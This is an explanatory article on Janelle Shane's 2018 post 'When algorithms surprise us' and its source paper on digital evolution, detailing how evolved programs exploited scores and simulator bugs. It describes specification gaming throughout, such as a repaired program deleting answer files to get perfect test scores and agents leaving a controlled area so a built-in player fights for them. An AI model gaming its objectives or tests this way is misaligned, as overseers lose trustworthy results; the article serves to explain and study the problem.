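# Janelle Shane's "When algorithms surprise us" (2018) and its examples of algorithms exploiting their objectives

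## What was the post, and where did its examples come from?

"When algorithms surprise us" is a short illustrated blog post about computer programs that scored well at a task without doing what their designers wanted. Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who experiments with machine learning in her spare time, published it on her blog, AI Weirdness, on 13 April 2018. Most of its twelve examples are no longer than a paragraph. Ten of the twelve come from one academic paper that had appeared five weeks earlier, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues (below, the Lehman paper).

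Shane begins by explaining that an ordinary programmer tells the computer exactly what to do, while in machine learning the programmer supplies the problem and the algorithm finds a method by trial and error. That method may solve a different problem from the one the programmer intended. Shane's first example is an image-recognition system that labelled empty green fields as containing sheep. The other eleven examples fall under three headings. "Bending the rules to win" describes two sets of simulated robots that scored well at travelling or jumping mainly by being tall. "Hacking the Matrix for superpowers" covers faults in simulated physics and computer games, and "Destructive problem-solving" covers programs that deleted data or crashed an opponent's machine. Shane closes by comparing these examples with biological evolution, warning programmers to check what their algorithms are really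 solving, and making a joke about cake.

### Evolutionary algorithms and their scores

Shane calls her subjects "machine learning algorithms" throughout the post. At least ten of the twelve are evolutionary algorithms, a narrower category that she never names. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, which may be body plans for a simulated robot, settings for a motor or whole computer programs. The computer tests every candidate and gives it a score. It discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and scores the copies, often repeating this for thousands of generations. Researchers call the automatic score the fitness function. Lehman and colleagues suggest that an obvious choice for a legged robot is the distance it walks before it falls. The designer's other hopes, such as that the robot will look like a walking animal, have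 no effect on which candidates survive.

This makes some of Shane's wording a little loose. She writes that robots "learned to twitch rapidly", but robots that happened to twitch scored higher than their rivals and left more copies, so twitching became more common without any single robot learning it.

An invented example shows how an algorithm can improve a sensible score while defeating its purpose. Suppose a bus company uses an evolutionary algorithm to improve its timetable, and the fitness function is the share of buses that arrive on time. The current timetable has 40 buses a day, and 34 are on time, so it scores 85%. The algorithm makes randomly altered copies, one of which lacks an 8 a.m. bus that always gets stuck in traffic. That copy has 34 of 39 buses on time, so it scores 87% and is kept. Its own copies lose other rush-hour buses, and some generations later the winner is a timetable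 with a single bus, at 4 a.m., and a score of 100%. Each of these changes raised the score, but the final timetable is useless to people who took the rush-hour buses to work.

The usual name for this today is specification gaming, which means behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended. "Reward hacking" means nearly the same, but people mostly use it for systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from a numerical reward. Neither term occurs in the post, and both can suggest that the programs intended to cheat, which they did not. In a MetaFilter thread about the post, *(they first learned to manipulate time to make this possible)* (2018), started on 17 April, one commenter pointed out that a model only "wants" to minimise or maximise a function that people wrote, and that if they wrote the wrong one, "that's on you". That description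 fits the bus timetable well, but it fits less well where the function was reasonable and the fault lay in the simulated world, as in several of Shane's examples.

An algorithm is a list of unambiguous instructions, but its output can still surprise the person who wrote it. Lehman and colleagues explain this by citing a standard result of computer science that, for many programs, nobody can work out the outcome without running them. They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning how it turned out. The warning is quite relevant to a post like Shane's, which gives the loophole and its explanation together.

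### From a lecture in 2002 to a thread in March 2018

In an interview, Penumbric's *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, Shane traced her interest in stories of this kind to 2002, when she was leaving school for Michigan State University and went to a lecture there by Eric Goodman, a professor who worked on such algorithms. Goodman described car bumpers whose evolved, organic-looking shapes crumpled well for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. He also described chemists who wanted the most stable arrangement of the atoms in a molecule. The algorithm had no rule against two atoms sharing a location, so it put all of them at one point. Shane gave a similar account of the talk in Gizmodo's *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil* (2019), where she also recalled a camera or microscope design that worked very well except that one lens was 50 feet thick.

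The atom and lens stories both appear in the Lehman paper. William Punch, a co-author who was also at Michigan State, had worked with physicists looking for low-energy structures of carbon, and the algorithm put all the carbon atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their model, but the next run got another excellent score by breaking another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. This is very probably the story Goodman told. The lens comes from work by Christian Gagné and colleagues, whose evolved design beat two supposedly optimal families of designs by a factor of two and included a lens over 20 metres thick. Fifty feet is about 15 metres, so the figure changed somewhere in the retelling. Lehman and colleagues wrote the paper partly because researchers had passed these stories on by word of mouth, which is "prone to error and outright loss". Shane used neither story in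 the post, but the lens appears in her 2019 book, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*.

Shane has a master's degree in physics and a doctorate in engineering, and did graduate work on high-powered lasers, according to her publisher's biography, Hachette's *Janelle Shane*. A list of recipes from a text-generating neural network, which called for shredded bourbon and chopped water, drew her back to algorithms. She tried the technique on her own laptop and has blogged about the results since 2016, according to Scientific American's *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*. By early 2018 she had an audience for her writing about machine errors. On 8 March, at a data conference in San Jose, she gave a ten-minute keynote on some of the ways algorithms fail, *Sprouted clams and stanky bean* (2018).

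The Lehman paper appeared the next day, 9 March. Shane quoted from it in a thread of twelve tweets, apparently on 13 March, and published the post a month later. To the examples in the thread, the post added the robots that flew by clapping their body parts together and those that swung a leg into the air instead of jumping.

### How Lehman and colleagues collected the anecdotes

Lehman and Clune, both then at Uber AI Labs, organised the paper with Dusan Misevic of the Center for Research and Interdisciplinarity in Paris. They sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, the field that studies evolutionary processes inside computers. They received more than 90 submissions and chose 32, which represented the work of over 50 researchers, many of whom became co-authors.

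The organisers had good reason to ask for stories, because most of these events had never been published and the people who had been present were the best source for them. When an algorithm exploits a loophole in an experiment, the researcher usually closes it, reruns the experiment and publishes only the second run. Surprise is also subjective, which makes it a poor fit for a scientific paper. Lehman and colleagues describe the stories they gathered as first-hand and fact-checked, and call them a "greatest hits" collection. Shane then picked her favourites from it. Because the examples were selected twice for entertainment value, they are good evidence that such things happen but no evidence of how often.

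Lehman and colleagues sorted the anecdotes into four categories, and Shane drew on two of them. The first covers cases in which the researcher's score measured something other than what the researcher wanted. The bus timetable would belong here. They called this category "selection gone wild" in the March 2018 version and misspecified fitness functions in the 2020 journal version. They relate it to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to optimise it, and they think this gap is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises its practitioners. They add that exploiting a loophole in the score is often simpler for an evolutionary algorithm than doing the task.

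The second category, unintended debugging, covers simulator bugs and other faults in software or hardware. Physics simulations take shortcuts to save time, and some of these give wrong results in rare conditions that a human tester might never encounter. An evolutionary algorithm tries many odd candidates, and any that happens to benefit from an error gets a high score and many descendants. The authors consider this useful in a way, since the researcher learns of a bug that would otherwise have stayed in the code.

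A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the trick would work outside the computer. A real tower that toppled over would cover some ground, so the falling robots exploited a flaw in the scoring. No real robot could fly by clapping, so the clapping robots exploited a flaw in the simulated physics. A less clear case is a program that deleted the file of correct answers and got full marks because of how the test handled a missing file. Lehman and colleagues put it in the first category, though it could as easily go in the second.

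Shane's three headings cut across these categories, as the table shows.

| Example in the post | Shane's heading | Origin | Category in the Lehman paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields labelled as sheep | (opening) | Shane's earlier look at an image recogniser | Not in the paper |
| Tower that falls over | Bending the rules | Karl Sims, 1994 | Selection gone wild |
| Leg-kicking "jumper" | Bending the rules | Peter Krcah | Selection gone wild |
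| Twitching swimmer | Hacking the Matrix | Karl Sims | Unintended debugging |
| Robot vibrating on the floor | Hacking the Matrix | Nick Cheney and colleagues | Unintended debugging |
| Clapping to fly | Hacking the Matrix | Karl Sims | Unintended debugging |
| Q*bert | Hacking the Matrix | University of Freiburg | Unintended debugging |
| Doom | Hacking the Matrix | Separate work on game-playing | Not in the paper |
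| Aircraft landing | Hacking the Matrix | Robert Feldt, 1997 | Unintended debugging |
| Emptied list | Destructive problem-solving | Automated program repair | Selection gone wild |
| Deleted answers | Destructive problem-solving | Automated program repair | Selection gone wild |
| Tic-tac-toe | Destructive problem-solving | Class contest at the University of Texas at Austin, 1997 | Unintended debugging |

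The 9 March version of the paper did not include the Q*bert example. Lehman and colleagues added it in a revision on 29 March, two weeks before the post, along with two new authors from Freiburg, Patryk Chrabaszcz and Frank Hutter. Shane most likely took the example from that revision, because her description of the blinking platforms and rising score follows the added entry closely.

Only the sheep and Doom examples therefore came from elsewhere. The Doom player found a trick that worked only in what Shane calls its "hallucinated dream-version" of the game. The sheep example differs from the others because an image recogniser learns from labelled pictures and has no simulated world to exploit. A Balloon Juice post about Shane's book identifies the system as Microsoft's Azure. As a commenter on MetaFilter explained, if sheep and grass appear only together in the training pictures, the system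 cannot tell which of the two the label refers to. The fault was in the training pictures, and a better scoring rule would not have fixed it.

### What Shane left out

Shane used nothing from the paper's remaining two categories, "exceeded expectations" and "convergence with biology", which contain the successes. For instance, Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after an injury, so they had an evolutionary algorithm search for the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. One combination required that no foot touch the ground at all, which the team assumed was impossible. The algorithm found a legitimate solution in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another experiment, by Laura Grabowski and colleagues, digital organisms followed a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it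 ended, so the best anyone expected was one step too many and a small penalty. One run produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end.

Babak Hodjat's example is the hardest to judge from the post alone. Hodjat gave an evolutionary system the standard problem of learning to forward the right one of several input signals, and it returned solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected it was cheating, so they tested every possible input and found that every answer was correct. The system needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. The experimenters' suspicion was reasonable but wrong, whereas Feldt had been right to look for a bug when he saw suspiciously good aircraft landings.

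In the post, Cheney's soft-bodied robots vibrate across the floor because of a fault in the simulator. The Lehman paper also includes robots from the same line of work that crawled like inchworms, using opposing muscle groups, and others that used stiff, bone-like material to support long thin legs and galloped somewhat like horses.

Shane also left out one of the paper's best stories. Charles Ofria, at Michigan State, wanted to study digital organisms that could not evolve to copy themselves faster. The organisms had no fitness function. They competed for room and computing time, and the faster copiers spread. To screen out improvements, Ofria paused the system at every mutation and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. Copying rates levelled off but then began to rise again, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and organisms had evolved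 to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. Performing certain tasks sped up copying, and after Ofria switched to random inputs, the organisms evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, as the experiment ran, any organism about to copy itself faster than its ancestors.

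## How did simulated creatures score well without walking, jumping or swimming properly?

Five of the post's twelve examples involve simulated creatures. The falling tower and the leg-kicking jumper exploited flawed scores, so the designer had to change the measurement. The twitching swimmer, the vibrating robot and the clapping jumper exploited flawed physics, so the simulator needed changes.

Three of the five come from Karl Sims, who worked at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Each creature was a set of rigid blocks connected by joints, with a small neural network that applied forces at the joints. Body and network evolved together. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a video of the results, shows creatures that swim, walk, jump and fight over a green cube. Sims also kept a reel of "bloopers" in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

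### Flawed scores: the tower and the pole

Sims wanted creatures that could travel over land. According to Lehman and colleagues, the score was a creature's average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the first attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over.

Taller creatures scored higher because falling over moved their centre of mass further. A uniform tower of height L has its centre of mass at L/2. If the tower topples stiffly about its base, that point swings through a quarter circle and lands L/2 to the side. Over ten seconds this gives an average velocity of L/20, so a tower 2 metres high scores 0.1 metres per second and one 10 metres high scores 0.5, without using any muscles. Almost any mutation that made a tower taller therefore raised its score, whereas a leg is of little use until its joints and the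 network controlling them work together. Some creatures also somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

To stop tall creatures from scoring by falling over, Sims let each creature settle before scoring began. The simulation first ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. Without friction, the ground could not push a tower sideways, so its centre of mass came straight down, and the tower was already lying flat when scoring started.

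Shane's account on AI Weirdness is accurate but brief. Her phrase "assembled itself into a tall tower" might suggest that a creature built itself during the test, but it inherited its body and began the test upright.

The settling period dealt with towers, but other creatures could still score well without travelling properly. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe rebuilding Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 with a commercial physics engine. Many of their swimmers gave a single push and then drifted to a halt. This was enough to beat most of the random creatures in the early generations, and the population often got stuck there. Sims had dealt with this by giving more weight to speed near the end of the test, but that helped Taylor and Massey only somewhat. Other creatures started the test folded up and then unfolded in one direction,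 which shifted the centre of mass much as toppling does. Taylor and Massey tried scoring each creature by the body part that had moved least. They thought a careful enough score could rule out every such trick, but they had wanted to describe the behaviour only in general terms and leave the rest to the algorithm.

In a 2018 reinforcement learning experiment by Ha, a program that could alter its own body developed extremely long legs and also reached its goal by falling towards it. The experiment appears in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a public list of such cases kept by Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind.

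Peter Krčah, at Charles University in Prague, bred creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krčah therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower scores almost nothing on this measure, but some of the new creatures were extremely tall and improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold.

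Krčah watched the creatures and found that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air. If the foot ends up directly above the head, the score is roughly the length of the pole, so improving tenfold on a 7 cm jump takes a pole of about 70 cm. The large head helped because a body turning in the air rotates about its centre of mass, so when most of the mass is at one end, the other end moves farther.

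The new score failed because it tracked one particular block. Sims had scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part. If the computer rechecks which part is lowest at each moment, a somersault earns a very low score, because the head is near the ground when the foot is in the air. Lehman and colleagues do not report how Krčah closed the second loophole.

Shane's retelling differs from Lehman and colleagues' account in a few places. In her AI Weirdness post, the first score is the height of the tallest block, whereas they give the height of the centre of gravity. Either would favour a tower. Shane also leaves out the creatures that did jump, which makes the first score look worse than it was. The "robot can-can" is a larger change. The creature did kick, but the kick started a fall in which its whole body turned upside down, while a can-can dancer stays standing on the other leg.

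The experiment was part of a study of faster evolutionary algorithms. Krčah's slides for a talk on the study, *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008), list jumping as one of four test tasks, along with walking, swimming and following a light, but do not mention the poles. Krčah compared the algorithms by how many creatures each had to test before one reached a set winning score. The comparison depends heavily on the score measuring the intended skill, since a somersaulting pole could reach the winning score as easily as a jumper.

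### Flawed physics: swimming by twitching

For the swimmers, Sims switched off gravity, added water resistance and rewarded speed. Some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. Shane attributes the extra energy to floating-point rounding errors. Lehman and colleagues attribute it to a different kind of error, caused by the Euler method that Sims's simulator first used to calculate motion.

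Rounding errors occur because a computer stores each number to a limited number of digits, as when a calculator shows one third as 0.3333333. The Euler method's error would remain even if the computer stored every digit. The method divides time into short steps, calculates how fast everything is moving and accelerating at the start of each step, and treats those values as constant until the next. Real forces change during the step, so the calculated path departs from the true one, and the error is larger when the motion changes faster.

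A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring makes a convenient illustration, because its energy should never change. Suppose it oscillates at ω radians per second and the simulator uses steps of h seconds. Plot the weight's velocity against ω times its displacement. The true motion traces a circle, and the energy is proportional to the square of the circle's radius, r. The Euler method replaces each short arc of the circle with a straight line along the tangent, of length ωhr. A tangent leads out of the circle, and by Pythagoras's theorem the new squared radius is

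r² + (ωhr)² = r²(1 + (ωh)²)

Each step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)². With h = 0.01, one second takes 100 steps. At ω = 1, or about one bounce every six seconds, the weight's energy grows by about 1% in that second. At ω = 30, or nearly five bounces a second, each step adds 9%, and the energy grows about 5,500-fold in one second.

Halving the step cuts that factor to about 86. Rounding errors do not shrink this way, because shorter steps mean more calculations and more rounding. They are also much smaller. Even with numbers stored to about seven digits, rounding over 100 steps would typically change the energy by less than 0.01%.

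These figures do not carry over to Sims's creatures, because the creatures were not springs and the water slowed them down. The pattern still fits Lehman and colleagues' description of a method that worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast. It may also explain why the twitching parts were small. Sims set the strength of each simulated muscle by the cross-section of the parts it joined, while a part's mass depended on its volume. As a part shrinks, its mass falls faster than its cross-section, so a muscle can shake it harder.

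Shane's explanation may come from Sims, who warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would exploit even round-off errors. By then Sims had switched to a more accurate method that adjusts its step size based on an estimate of its error.

Better software did not remove the problem altogether. Taylor and Massey used time steps of 0.05 seconds, and some creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine to handle at that step size. Numerical errors built up until the creature "exploded", with its parts flying off in random directions. Shorter steps would have made the simulation more stable but slower, and each run already took four to eight hours. Taylor and Massey instead counted the engine's warnings and stopped testing any creature that caused too many.

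### Flawed physics: sinking into the floor

The simulator behind Shane's vibrating robots set the length of its own time steps, and a creature's body could affect that length. In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cubes, or cells, on a grid with room for 1,000. Some cells swelled and shrank by 20% in a regular rhythm, like muscles, while others were passive and either soft or stiff. A robot's score was how far its centre of mass had moved after ten of these cycles.

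To save computing time, the simulator estimated the longest time step it could safely use. Lehman and colleagues write that it treated creatures with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter time steps. Creatures therefore evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long time steps. In one long step, a cell at the bottom of the body could move from above the ground to below it before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cell back out, and repeated pushes made the creature vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

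The length of the step can matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a cell is falling at 1 metre per second. If the step lasts a thousandth of a second, the cell can be up to 1 mm into the floor when the floor first pushes back, compared with 10 mm if the step lasts a hundredth of a second. If the floor pushes like a spring, whose stored energy grows with the square of the distance, ten times the depth means up to a hundred times the energy. A real cell would slow down as it compressed the floor, but the simulated one reaches that depth still moving at full speed.

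Hiller and Lipson (2012) explain in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* that they chose a soft floor because a very stiff one would have forced the simulator, VoxCad, to take very short time steps. They made the floor only as stiff as whatever cell was touching it, and accepted "significant floor penetration in some cases" because the overall behaviour still looked right. VoxCad also uses a form of Euler integration, but it calculates the new speed first and uses that to find the new position. This prevents the steady growth of energy in the spring example, so the robots' extra energy most likely came from the floor.

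It is less clear why having few cells helped. Under Hiller and Lipson's rule, the longest safe time step depends on how stiff the connections between cells are and how light the cells are, not on how many cells there are. A creature could therefore lengthen its time step by losing stiff cells, but not by losing soft ones of the same size. Cheney's team may have used a modified version of the simulator, or Lehman and colleagues may have simplified the story.

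To fix the exploit, the team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum creature size and adjusted how the time step was calculated. Cheney and colleagues do not mention the exploit in their 2013 paper. They describe a gait called "Jitter", in which a robot bounces its back section up and down to push itself forward, but treat it as an ordinary way of moving.

Shane was referring to all of this when she wrote in her AI Weirdness post that the robots "first learned to manipulate time", the phrase that gave the MetaFilter thread its title. The simulated seconds passed as before, but the amount of time between one calculation and the next changed. Readers of the post could not have worked this out, because Shane does not mention the missing cells.

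### Flawed physics: jumping by clapping

Sims's other physics bug appeared when he tried to evolve jumping. When two parts of a real body collide, they push on each other equally and in opposite directions, so the collision cannot lift the body as a whole. Sims's collision code broke this rule in the rare case when the corners of two body parts touched in a certain way. The error threw the creature into the air, "like super-strong grasshoppers" in the words of Lehman and colleagues. Shane's "clap to fly" makes the trick sound easier than it was, because in her post any collision between two body parts is enough. After Sims fixed this and the earlier faults, the creatures evolved many other unexpected ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

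The same kind of bug has since appeared in other software. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a 2019 video by Code Bullet in which creatures in a two-dimensional physics engine pushed one leg inside the other and slid along the ground.

Krčah had a warning, because a nearly tenfold improvement looks odd, but the scores looked normal in a March 2026 case described in the University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026). A student using a standard evolutionary algorithm on simulated soft robots sent the supervisor a graph of the best score in each generation. The curve started low, rose and levelled off, as it should when the algorithm is working well. The supervisor knew the task was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot, which turned out to be flying away because of a bug in the simulated physics. The supervisor points out that such bugs are usually easy to find in virtual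 robots because people can watch them move, but the same thing could happen in problems that are much harder to visualise.

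## How did programs pass tests and win games without doing the task?

The post's other seven examples are an aircraft brake, two programs being repaired automatically, a board game, two video games and an image recogniser. In several of them, the only sign of trouble was a score that looked too good, and someone had to work out which part of the test was at fault.

### An enormous braking force that counted as zero

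In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for a system that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets how hard to brake them. Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt expected to wait many generations for a good program, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. When a program braked with enormous force, the value for the force on the hook grew too large to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force does no harm to the aircraft, cable or pilot, so the program got a perfect score.

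A 16-bit counter shows how a huge number can become zero. It holds whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, and adding one more takes it back to 0. It therefore stores 65,536 as 0 and 70,000 as 4,464. Only multiples of 65,536 become zero, but many other huge forces would become small enough to look safe. Shane's phrase "very *small* force", in the AI Weirdness post, is a fair description of this. Her phrase "overflow the program's memory" is less accurate, because only the space for one number overflowed.

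One difficulty with this explanation is that programmers normally store quantities such as forces as floating-point numbers, which do not wrap round to zero. Under the usual standard, a result that is too large becomes the special value infinity, which would fail any limit on force. The simulator probably used whole numbers somewhere in the calculation, or converted the force to a whole number.

Feldt's own papers do not settle the matter. *Specification Gaming Examples* cites Feldt (1998), *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, as the original source, but that paper does not mention the overflow. According to the paper, the evolved programs could use floating-point numbers, and Feldt's simulator was a Java version of an older one in C. In Java, integers wrap around when they overflow, but floating-point numbers do not. The overflow story comes from Lehman and colleagues,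 one of whom is Feldt.

It is also unclear how an aircraft could stop if the braking force was zero. In the 1998 experiment, a program was penalised if the aircraft ran past 335 metres, if the cable or hook was strained too much, or if the pilot was slowed by more than 2.8 g. With no braking force, the aircraft would have overrun and the program would have scored badly. The 1997 score may have given less weight to stopping, or the simulator may have used the true force to slow the aircraft and the overflowed one to assess the damage. The second explanation would fit Lehman and colleagues' statement that the fault lay in the calculation for the hook.

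Feldt had apparently dealt with the bug by the 1998 experiment, because its results were far from perfect. Feldt evolved 80 programs and tested each on 10,000 combinations of aircraft mass and speed. The best program failed 392 tests and the worst failed 3,609. Many of the failures involved too much force on the hook or the pilot, which an overflow to zero would have hidden. In the doctoral thesis *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), Feldt concluded that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

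Lehman and colleagues and Shane both set the story on an aircraft carrier, but the 1998 paper and Feldt (1999), *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, describe a runway. The difference doesn't affect the bug. Shane also leaves out a practical lesson that Feldt drew from the work. The 1998 paper warns that the environment used to score the programs must be free of errors, since one mistake there affects every program. The thesis makes use of this weakness with a tool that searches for test cases likely to expose faults in a programmer's code or its specification.

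### An empty list and a missing answer file

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty programs. The user supplies a program and a set of tests, and the fitness function counts how many tests each altered copy passes. Lehman and colleagues describe a trial at MIT Lincoln Labs on a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list.

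A computer can check the order of a list by looking for any number smaller than the one before it. An empty list contains no such number, so it passes, as would a list containing only the number 7, whatever the input. To rule out these answers, a test must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. The researchers could easily overlook this second check, because a human programmer asked to fix a sorting program would not hand in one that returned nothing. Lehman and colleagues blame the problem on tests written with human programmers in mind. Random changes are also more likely to stop a program from producing any output than to correct its particular mistake.

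Shane describes one algorithm that was meant to sort a list and "learned to delete the list". Two programs were involved, a faulty sorter and GenProg, which was altering it. The altered sorter returned an empty list, and nothing in Lehman and colleagues' account suggests that it deleted the original numbers.

In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time each candidate program could use, to stop any that got stuck in a loop. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. They never reached the limit, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them.

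The post's next example also comes from program repair. The researchers scored each candidate program by how close its output came to the correct output, which they had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring code gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

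Shane writes that the algorithm "found where the answers were stored" and deleted them in order to score perfectly, which suggests that it searched for the files and had a reason to remove them. Random changes to a program can produce a command that deletes files without any such search. Even an unlikely command can turn up when many programs are tested. If one altered program in 10,000 deletes the answers, an experiment that tests 1,000 programs in each of ten generations has a 63% chance of running at least one that does.

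When one of Sims's towers grew taller, it outscored its shorter rivals and left more copies, so the towers improved step by step. The program that deleted the answers had no such advantage, because its peers got perfect scores as well. From then on all the candidates were tied, so the search could no longer use the score to find a real repair. These perfect scores fit Lehman and colleagues' description of perfect solutions that appeared seemingly out of nowhere.

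*Specification Gaming Examples* has a slightly different version, in which the program deleted the correct output and then produced no output itself. If the scoring code treated a missing file as an empty one, the program's empty output would match it and get a perfect score. That would not explain perfect scores for peers that still printed wrong answers. For those, the scoring code must have passed any output when the file was missing.

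Shane titled the example "Solving the Kobayashi Maru test", after a training exercise in *Star Trek* that cadets cannot win. Captain Kirk, as a cadet, beat it by reprogramming the simulator. Like Kirk, the program changed the test instead of passing it, but Kirk did so on purpose. Lehman and colleagues add that in all these cases the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

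### A move too far away to store

The tic-tac-toe contest was the final project in Risto Miikkulainen's 1997 graduate course on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin. Players had to get five in a row on an infinite board. According to Lehman and colleagues, most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One student instead evolved a neural network that took in the state of the board and gave the coordinates of its next move.

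The network could place its mark on very distant squares because its output units were exponential. Such a unit turns an internal value x into an output of e^x, where e is about 2.718, so a value of 5 gives about 148 and a value of 10 gives about 22,000. Small changes in the network could therefore move the mark from the middle of the board to somewhere very far away. Exponential units were a sensible way to cover a large board with few outputs, and the student had not designed them as an attack.

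Opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the network's distant mark, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. If they stored every square, a board extending to coordinate 100,000 in each direction would have been about 200,000 squares wide and high, or 40 billion squares. At one byte per square, that takes 40 gigabytes, while a typical personal computer of 1997 had a few dozen megabytes. Even a board that reached only coordinate 4,000 would have needed 64 megabytes. An opponent that stored a list of the occupied squares would have needed only a few bytes for each move, however distant, and could have treated the faraway mark as a missed turn.

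The strategy depended on a fault in the other students' programs. Distant moves could spread through the population only if they won games during its evolution, so the network had probably been playing against programs with the same weakness. Shane describes the mechanism correctly, but some of her details differ from those given by Lehman and colleagues. She says the algorithm was "winning all its games", while they write only that the move led to a lot of wins. They also do not mention the programs playing "remotely", and Shane leaves out that the contest required five in a row.

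### Nearly a million points in Q*bert

In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid and completes each level by changing the colour of every platform. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used it as one of eight games to test a simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s. In each round, the computer made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network and played a game with each, using the game's score as the fitness function. It then averaged the 50 highest-scoring copies into a new network, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

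One network completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit without the game moving on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. Shane writes of "a very specific series of moves", which may be right, but they did not identify one.

The trick also failed more often than it worked. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the finished network in 30 games, each starting with a random delay of up to 30 steps, and 22 games ended with a low score. The average score was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Those figures fit eight games of about 970,000 points and 22 of a few thousand, so probably no game scored near the average. Two other training runs of the same algorithm averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points.

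Another of their networks found a way to score in *Q\*bert* without a bug. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The player lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so the network could keep repeating this. In most runs of the same algorithm on the submarine game *Seaquest*, the submarine just dived to the bottom and fired left and right until it ran out of oxygen.

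Whether the million points count as a failure depends on what the researchers wanted. The stated aim was a high score, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues presented exploiting the bug as an interesting solution. The result would be useless to someone who wanted to know how well a program could learn to play *Q\*bert* as the game's makers intended.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the Lehman paper, shows the difference more clearly. Researchers were using reinforcement learning to train programs to command small teams in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The rewards rose as expected, but when the researchers watched the games, they saw that the programs were leaving the area where they had control of their teams. The game's built-in computer player then took over the teams and fought for them. The programs earned high rewards this way but learned nothing about fighting.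 The researchers fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary.

### Fireballs that existed only in an imitation of Doom

The Doom example comes from *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber tested whether a program could learn a game by practising in an imitation of it that another program had built from recordings. In their version of Doom, monsters across the room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

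Ha and Schmidhuber began by recording 10,000 games of random play. One neural network learned to compress each picture from the game into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player was about to die, from the current numbers and the player's action. Once trained, the second network could replace the game. Ha and Schmidhuber then evolved a small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely inside this imitation. The Doom player therefore also came from an evolutionary algorithm, as did ten of Shane's other eleven examples.

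In early experiments, the controller moved in ways that sometimes kept the monsters from ever firing and made fireballs go out as they formed. Neither happens in the real game. The imitation had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that a random player rarely reached, and the controller scored well by moving into those situations. The controller also received the imitation's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

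Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the imitation less predictable. The second network gives a range of possible next moments, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the computer samples from that range. A trick that relies on one exact response often fails when the response varies, but keeping well clear of fireballs still works. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 games of the real Doom.

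| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
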